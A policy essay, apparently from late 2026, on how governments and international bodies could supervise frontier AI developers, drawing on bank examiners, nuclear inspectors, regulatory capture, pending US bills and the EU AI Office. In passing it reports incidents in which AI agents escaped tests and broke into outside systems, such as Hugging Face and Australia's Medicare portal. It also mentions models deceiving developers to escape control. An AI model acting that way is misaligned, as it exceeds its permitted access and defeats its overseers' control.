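Wills concedes that many of the gravest risks are speculative, which seems a weak basis for such broad powers. He replies that supervisors can watch for a danger before anyone imposes restrictions. This argument justifies the power to obtain information more than the power to block, and a legislature could demand stronger evidence for blocking. Wills also worries that the supervisors' remit will grow, and he would limit it to the most serious risks.

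Supervisors can also easily abuse their discretion quietly. In 2016 the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, reported that the agency's officials had used "strong moral suasion" to make banks stop offering loans against tax refunds. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was at least a letter, which a journalist could obtain and a court could review, whereas a supervisor's hint in a meeting may leave nothing to appeal against. Requiring supervisors to record every request, including informal ones, would help, though it would also make the meetings less frank and therefore less useful.

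The success of supervision depends on the supervisors. They may lack skill or grow too deferential to the companies, and foreign spies would want to steal what they know. Supervisors could reduce the risk of theft by examining models on the companies' premises and taking no copies.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

The economist Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues described in 2015 how the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. In 2014 it had teams of roughly 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banks. The teams spent most of their time on reports that the banks sent daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. They also met the banks' managers regularly and asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Several times a year they investigated one subject in depth.

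Supervisors do not have to work in the bank's building. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, stations examiners at the largest banks, while British regulators generally do not. Nuclear inspectors have more reason to be on site, because there they can see a leaking pipe or a distracted operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore keeps resident inspectors at every operating American plant. Much of an AI supervisor's work would involve records and test results and might be done off site, though chance conversations with engineers would be harder from a distance.

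There is good evidence that bank supervision reduces risk. In 1983 the office that oversaw savings banks in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its examiners. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that its savings banks then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with how risky the banks were, so the loss of supervision is the likely cause.

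*Noisy Experts?* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) found that bank safety ratings depended partly on the examiner, even among banks with the same finances. Predictions of the banks' health got worse when a simple formula replaced the examiners, but improved when the examiners' discretion was moderately limited. This supports giving supervisors a common method and letting them depart from it within limits. That is harder to do for AI, because AI safety has no equivalent of banking's agreed measures of capital and losses.

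Permanent supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, acid ate a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid before workers found it in March 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The commission's chairman disputed that conclusion.

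### How closeness breeds capture

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim's confidential 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, hesitated to challenge their own superiors, and weakened their findings to reach consensus. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Although nobody had bribed the examiners, they had a reason to defer, because they depended on bankers for information every day and a hostile examiner might get less of it.

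Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as one of a new group of specialist examiners and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one, the New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team questioned Goldman about the deal but did not try to undo it.

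The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A judge had already dismissed Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether her account was true. Dudley told a Senate committee that a supervisor was more like "a fire warden", who makes sure the building will not burn, than a policeman on the beat.

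Segarra's recordings cannot show whether she was right about Goldman's policy. She also had a grievance, and seven months on one team is a narrow basis for judging an institution. But Beim had described the same deference two years before she arrived, in a review that the New York Fed itself commissioned. Together, the two accounts are strong evidence of a deferential culture, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because they do not show that the banks set out to create it.

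Frontier AI could make the problem worse. A bank examiner may admire the bankers' skill and salaries, but an AI supervisor might also come to believe, as many of the company's staff do, that the company is saving the world.

### What studies find on staff rotation

Moving supervisors between companies is the obvious remedy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. The best evidence on rotation comes from related kinds of inspection:

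- Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the same factory before.
- Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese accounting firms, which must replace the partner in charge of a company's audit every few years. Auditors corrected the company's accounts more often in the old partner's last year and the new partner's first.
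- Klaus Abbink ran a laboratory game in which players acting as businesses could bribe players acting as officials. Pairing them with someone new each round reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions that followed.

A possible innocent explanation for the factory result is that factories fixed their problems after the first visit. The Chinese study is more persuasive because the outgoing partner also became stricter, presumably knowing that a successor would soon check the work. The prospect of rotation may therefore improve a supervisor's behaviour.

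The agency also loses knowledge when it rotates supervisors. A new supervisor may need a year to understand how a company trains its models and whose assurances to believe. Replacing a few people at a time reduces the loss. If a team of 15 replaced its three longest-serving members each year, nobody would stay longer than five years, but at least 12 would always have a year's experience of the company.

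If supervisors rotated among only about five companies, each would soon return to one they had supervised before, and would bring knowledge of each company's secrets into its rivals' offices. Adding a second set of examiners might work better. American banks with state charters often alternate between federal and state examiners, and a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The alternation let researchers measure the states' leniency more clearly than they otherwise could have.

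### Three federal proposals

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by early December 2026. All would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They divide the tasks differently:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
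|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Who can block a release | The government | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs | The Commerce Secretary |
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | No | Yes |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | A licence before release | Yes |
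| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. It grew out of a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Trahan on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) noted that this version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

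The revised bill would still not satisfy the groups, among them Consumer Reports and Common Cause, that wrote to Senate leaders in September. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), set out minimum conditions for any federal law, including binding safety standards set by government.

MONITOR would turn the informal licensing of 2026 into law. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies". His bill leaves the testing to private organisations, so it carries the risk of lenient auditors. It would at least force the government to make a formal decision, which a company could contest more easily than a telephone call.

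SAFE comes closest to Wills's model. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This might have helped at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, because an evaluator in the building could have asked senior managers about the early signs that one team had seen, if someone on that team had mentioned them. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, and violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

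SAFE's most far-reaching provision would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That would be a remarkable amount of discretion for a body whose director a president can dismiss at will.

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months later. If a president signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. If AI kept improving at about twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. During that period, the secretary could stop a model but would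 lack the evaluators who could advise when to do so. It would make more sense to put evaluators in place first and leave the detailed standards for later.

None of the three is law. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that no AI bill had reached a vote of the full House. Bills lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again, under Democratic leadership.

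### The case for a new expert agency

All three bills put the regulator in an existing department and confine it to frontier AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to create a new expert agency with a much wider remit. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies, much as programmers build up "technical debt" through quick fixes that make every later change to the software harder. The use of export controls against Anthropic is an example of regulatory debt.

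Their agency would require safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They argue that AI companies depend on markets Congress never properly regulated. The companies train models on data from the web and data brokers, run them on a few firms' cloud computers and reach the public through search engines and app stores. They think rules for a handful of frontier companies may be necessary but would leave most of these problems unsolved.

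Wills instead wants a narrow mandate that keeps supervisors' attention on the worst risks. A broader mandate could help prevent capture, because an agency that oversees many industries depends less on any one of them, and officials who enforce competition law have a professional reason to distrust a dominant company. But Google, Meta and Microsoft are powerful in several of the markets that Ramzanali and Lenhart have in mind, so a broader mandate would also give those companies more reasons to fight the agency and more favours to seek from it. Because a new agency would take years to build, Congress could start with a small supervisory unit and write the law so that a later agency could absorb it.

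### What the states already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

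New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. The department's staff already know how to examine companies that have more money and information than the department does.

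Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. They add that California will start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, under a bill that had stalled in 2025, SB 813. Massachusetts might go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate approved this requirement, but the House version of the bill omits it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

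These laws rely heavily on companies' own reports, so the definition of an incident matters a lot. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, shows that the state definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover models that deceive their developers to escape control. A company whose model broke into a stranger's server and hurt nobody could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. A supervisor with access to the company's records would not have to wait for the company's lawyers to decide whether the break-in counted as an incident.

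### Britain's public tester

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer than any other public body to having the skills that supervision would need. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said at the time that it was "not a regulator". It tests models, often before release, tells the developers what it finds and publishes some of the results. It cannot block a release or order a company to fix a fault.

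The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows what such a body can contribute. Its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But while an expert needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Customers and legislators could hardly have learned this from the companies' own publicity. The comparison covers only two models and does not show whether the institute's earlier findings caused the improvement.

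The institute's lack of power may make it easier to trust in one respect, because a company gains less by influencing a tester that cannot delay its product, and a minister cannot use the institute to ban a company's model. The institute has also been open about its own failures, as in its report on the July hacking exercise. A legal right to test models would prevent companies from withdrawing their cooperation after a harsh report. If somebody else still made the decisions about release, the testers would gain little additional power that anyone could abuse.

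### Pay and hiring

All of these designs require staff who could earn far more at the companies. Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, while ordinary US civil service pay is capped at just under $200,000. If an agency assigned a team of 20 to each of five companies, salaries would total up to $20 million a year at civil service rates, twice CAISI's entire budget, and $100 million at market rates.

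That is a small sum for a national government. Khan suggests that because there are only roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster to set up than a new industry of private assessors, and more independent. Congress has also let the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators pay above the usual federal scale, so the obstacle is more political than financial.

Wills doubts that governments will match private salaries, but thinks they can offer public service and real decisions to make. Britain's experience partly supports him. The AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay but far below what the companies offer, and has still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It did so without giving them any power over releases. It is unclear whether they will stay, and a supervisor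 who leaves after two years takes most of what they learned at public expense to their next employer, which may well be the company they supervised.

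## International and European oversight

A supervisor inside OpenAI could have questioned its managers about their agents, but an American supervisor would have had no duty to warn Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, the company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

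### The argument for an international overseer

The usual argument for oversight above the national level runs as follows:

1. The risks of frontier AI cross borders.
2. Each state favours its own companies.
3. No national regulator is therefore credible to other states.
4. Only an international overseer could be credible to all of them.

Few people dispute that the risks of frontier AI cross borders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that a local failure could spread to other countries. Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Stability Board, a forum of financial regulators, wrote to the G20 governments that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). But this alone does not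 call for an international overseer, because if an American regulator had made OpenAI secure its tests, Australians would have been as safe as Americans.

An American regulator answers to Americans, so it may neglect harm to people elsewhere. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost its American developer $300 million and prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, of which $200 million would fall on Americans. A regulator who counted only American gains and losses would allow the release, while one who counted everyone's would delay it.

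Governments also tend to protect their own companies. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should leave the most general models to codes of conduct. At the time, France and Germany each had a promising developer. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But governments don't always protect their own companies, since the Commerce Department's June order seriously harmed Anthropic.

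The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a biased regulator has no credibility at all. For decades most countries accepted the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of American aircraft without repeating all of its work, although the agency had obvious reasons to favour Boeing. They relied on its record until they came to doubt it. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China and the EU both grounded the aircraft before the United States did, China by two days.

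A national regulator can be credible abroad if other governments can check its work and act alone when they lose confidence in it. No AI regulator has a record of this yet. The argument is a good one for international checks on national regulators, but a weaker one for a single global regulator.

### The atomic energy model

Sam Altman's proposed forum takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its pattern. The agency, which dates from 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. Most of these countries accepted inspections when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The system works in four steps:

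1. A state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors measure the material and leave seals and cameras to reveal whether anyone moves it between visits.
3. If the amounts do not add up, the agency demands an explanation and can ask to see other sites.
4. If the state still does not comply, the agency's board of 35 governments can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

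Inspectors can verify only what they know about. Until 1991, Iraq's declared nuclear material passed inspection while the country ran a secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can refuse to sign it.

The agency also depends on the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false. North Korea expelled them ten years later, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Although the inspectors had found the problem, the Council's members could not agree on measures strong enough to stop North Korea.

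Part of the IAEA's approach to nuclear material fits AI. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips. Few companies make them, and the buildings that house them are large and hard to hide. States could declare their chips, and inspectors could count them. A count would show how much computing someone could do, but not what they had trained or how dangerous it was. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. AI has no fixed equivalent, because better methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so seals like those used on nuclear material would not reveal the theft.

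The Security Council veto is a bigger obstacle. The Council's five permanent members are also the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and they choose how much inspection to accept. Nuclear inspectors therefore work mainly in less powerful countries. An AI inspectorate would most need to inspect the United States and China, and either could veto a penalty against itself.

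### The civil aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards and audits the national authorities that inspect airlines and aircraft makers. It does not inspect these companies itself. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws and enough trained inspectors, and whether those inspectors make airlines fix the faults they find.

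ICAO publishes its main audit findings and leaves other governments to respond. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft itself. In 2015 its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reformed its aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

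This approach suits AI better in one important way, because companies would have to reveal their secrets only to their own government. International auditors would check whether that government's regulator had a right of access, enough skilled staff and a record of acting on what it found. An Australian minister, for example, would no longer have to rely on an American official's assurance that the American regulator was doing its job.

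But the auditors would have few effective procedures to audit. Bailey warned in his letter, as summarised in PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models. The United States, where most frontier companies are, has no agency with a clear statutory duty to manage either.

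Other countries would also have less leverage. Japan could pressure Thai airlines because they had to land in Japan, whereas the agent that entered the Medicare portal did not need Australia's permission to operate there. Australia could threaten to ban OpenAI's products, but a ban would also punish the Australians who use them.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN has a scientific panel and a discussion forum on AI, but neither has any power over companies. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses existing evidence for governments and does not prescribe policy. Its preliminary report covered subjects from security to children's safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary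 report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

The panel can work quickly, and published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But its members have no right to enter a company or see its records, so they depend on what others disclose. CFR's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a tension between scientists' need for freedom from political influence and governments' need for findings that take account of political realities. The panel would lose its main source of influence if it softened its warnings to please governments, but governments can also ignore warnings it doesn't soften.

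The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended for two days. An EU statement had welcomed it as a space for "tailored exchanges". The forum gives countries without a frontier company a chance to be heard, but it cannot impose binding rules.

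A network of national institutes has more technical skill. It began in November 2024 with ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members, which include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, are developing shared methods for testing models and documenting the results (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If two institutes test a model in the same way and get different results, each has a reason to look for its own mistake. However, the network has no authority over companies, China is not a member, and each institute brings only the access and staff it has at home.

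China has promoted its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The announcement lists aims but no power to test models or inspect developers. WAICO could give poorer countries more say over standards and access to technology, but it cannot do much about American companies unless the United States takes part.

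Canada wants stronger oversight, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" board. On 22 September Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN asking member states to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The signatories included Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). On the same day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

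Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years, and the name of his proposal suggests he has it in mind. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot force its members to do anything. Its standards matter because national financial regulators put them into effect, and few countries have an AI regulator that could do the same. In December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for the new body to start very soon (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

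### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is the strongest existing overseer of frontier AI above the national level. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models across all 27 EU countries, and since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers. The Act arranges them as steps of increasing severity, as Christoph explains:

- It can demand documents from a provider, such as test results and summaries of training data.
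- If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.
- It can require the provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could therefore owe $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for each violation of California's SB 53. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding, which would remedy the main defect of the White House accord.

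A recall would apply only in the EU. It could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but the company could go on training and testing it in California.

The office is also small. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Dividing the safety staff equally among five frontier companies would give each company seven or eight people, about half as many as the Federal Reserve assigned to a very large bank. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in 2027. Christoph notes that the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

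So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the models that pose the greatest risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, and most of the questions concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

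In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins: how many there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is slow for an emergency, given that the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, but the European procedure gives a company time to answer and a decision it can contest.

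The Act's exemption for research poses a serious legal difficulty for any investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Legal experts doubt this, since the agents escaped during testing. If the experts are right, the office may be able to withdraw a model from sale but not to punish careless testing before a model goes on sale.

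The office also relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Several campaign groups and researchers have asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their tests and computing power (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

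### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of a Commission department, not an independent agency. This has some advantages. A single enforcer prevents companies from seeking out the most lenient of 27 national regulators, and the Commission has experience from competition cases of disputes with very large companies. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

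The arrangement also exposes the office to politics. Member governments nominate the commissioners, who negotiate trade with the United States as well. After the Google fine, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A commissioner might therefore delay a case against OpenAI to protect European car exports, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from ordinary caution. The department that houses the office also has to promote the European technology industry, much as Congress required the Civil Aeronautics Board to both regulate and promote airlines.

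Europe has few frontier companies to protect, so it has less reason to be lenient toward the industry. For the same reason, Americans may suspect that Europe is strict because the companies are foreign. The office can be credible to Europeans without being credible in Washington, so even the best existing example does not fully solve the problem an international overseer is supposed to solve.

### The Digital Omnibus

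In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The part on AI became law in the summer of 2026. It postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

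The new law did not delay the office's powers over frontier models. Christoph explains that it gives the office more work, including sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The law also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

People disagree about why the Commission wanted the delay. The Commission said that companies needed technical standards to comply, and that these were not ready. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Campaigners accused the Commission of giving in to industry. The Financial Times reported that it was also under pressure from the Trump administration and American technology companies, although the Commission denied that Washington determined its laws.

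The official reason has some support, since both the standards and national governments were late. By March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact points they should have set up by August 2025, according to 高. But a government that wants to help an industry can also use a missed deadline as an excuse.

European industry and missing standards explain the delay better than American pressure does. If American pressure had been decisive, the obvious rules to delay would have been those for general-purpose models, which bear most directly on American frontier companies, but those rules stayed on schedule. The postponed rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers. American influence may still have played a part, since American companies also sell high-risk systems. On Carpenter and Moss's test, capture by European industry is plausible but unproven,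 because late standards might have led to the same postponement without any lobbying.

### American leadership or a treaty

Governments that want common rules could adopt standards set by the United States or negotiate a treaty. Adopting American standards would probably be faster, because most of the frontier companies are already under American law and few developers anywhere would want to lose American customers. Axios reports that Hassabis's standards body would use that leverage to test frontier models from every country, whether open or closed.

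Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, so their proposal reserves seats for allies. The June order against Anthropic strengthened this concern by treating users in allied countries as a security risk. At the G7 summit that month, the order added to European worries about dependence on American technology. The leaders discussed common principles but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. President Macron said that several democracies would start building a platform for common standards.

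Allies remain open to cooperation with Washington. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued at the G7 summit that Europeans and Americans share an interest in using the best models safely (ICTbusiness, *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*). But the current US administration is not offering to lead an international regulator. At a G20 meeting in September, it launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators (The Next Web, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied that the EU and the US often end up addressing the same safety concerns by different means (Axios, *EU tech chief*, 2026).

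American companies may set the standards instead. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards authority, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its rules could become the global default, though countries outside the United States would have no say in them.

China is the hardest country to bring into an American system. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Premier Li Qiang warned in 2025 that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. China has an interest in objecting because American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, but the objection is still reasonable. Just as no American company would send an unreleased model to Shanghai, no Chinese company could safely give one to a body that works closely with American intelligence.

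A treaty could include both countries on equal terms, but treaties are usually slow. The IAEA began work more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. The United States can ratify a treaty only with the support of two thirds of its Senate. Uuk notes that European officials hope the Democrats' victory in the midterms will make a global agreement easier. However, only the president can negotiate one for the United States.

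A narrow treaty could be much quicker. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted it only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September governments had agreed on a convention that requires states to notify one another promptly of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect in October. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it during the Cold War.

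A similar convention for AI would oblige the American government to warn Australia as soon as it learned that an American company's agent had entered an Australian system. It would not require anyone to hand over model weights or accept foreign inspectors. The United States would still need a domestic law requiring companies to report such incidents to the government promptly.

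## Safeguards against both industry and political control

A duty to report incidents achieves little if the official who receives the reports hides them, whether to please a company or a president. Legislators have several ways to keep that official honest, but some of these protect a regulator from one kind of pressure while exposing it to another.

### Boards, terms and party balance

A president or company can control an agency with a single head by winning over that one person. Congress has therefore often put several people in charge. On a typical five-member board, one member's term ends each year, so a new president might need three years to appoint a majority. Many laws also bar more than three of the five members from belonging to the same party.

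Limits on how many members of a board can belong to one party do put real opponents of the president on it, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). Sceptics had long suspected presidents of evading these limits by picking members of the other party who secretly agreed with them. The study used campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. The limits made only a modest difference until the early 1990s. President Carter, for example, often chose moderate Republicans. The effect then grew much stronger, probably because few conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans remained. The study does not show that boards with party limits make better decisions.

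A party limit also does not guarantee the other party any seats. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*, written before the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, President Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss 16 Democrats from 11 boards with party limits. The Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans to such boards and no Democrats. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, designed for five members, had shrunk to one, who continued to issue safety standards and settle cases alone.

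Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or by requiring four votes out of five, which would give the minority party a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists both options and warns that they could make an agency slow or unable to act. A president could also paralyse a board by dismissing enough of its members.

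If an AI regulator's board could not meet, the effect would depend on the rules for releasing models. No model could be released if each one needed the board's approval, but every model could be released if companies were free to proceed unless the board objected. The law should specify in advance what happens in this situation, perhaps by letting senior staff impose a short hold on a model while the board cannot meet.

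Courts may also strike down party limits. The law firm Cooley points out that *Slaughter* does not itself abolish them, but a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation thinks it opens the way to challenges against party limits and quorum rules.

### Funding by levy

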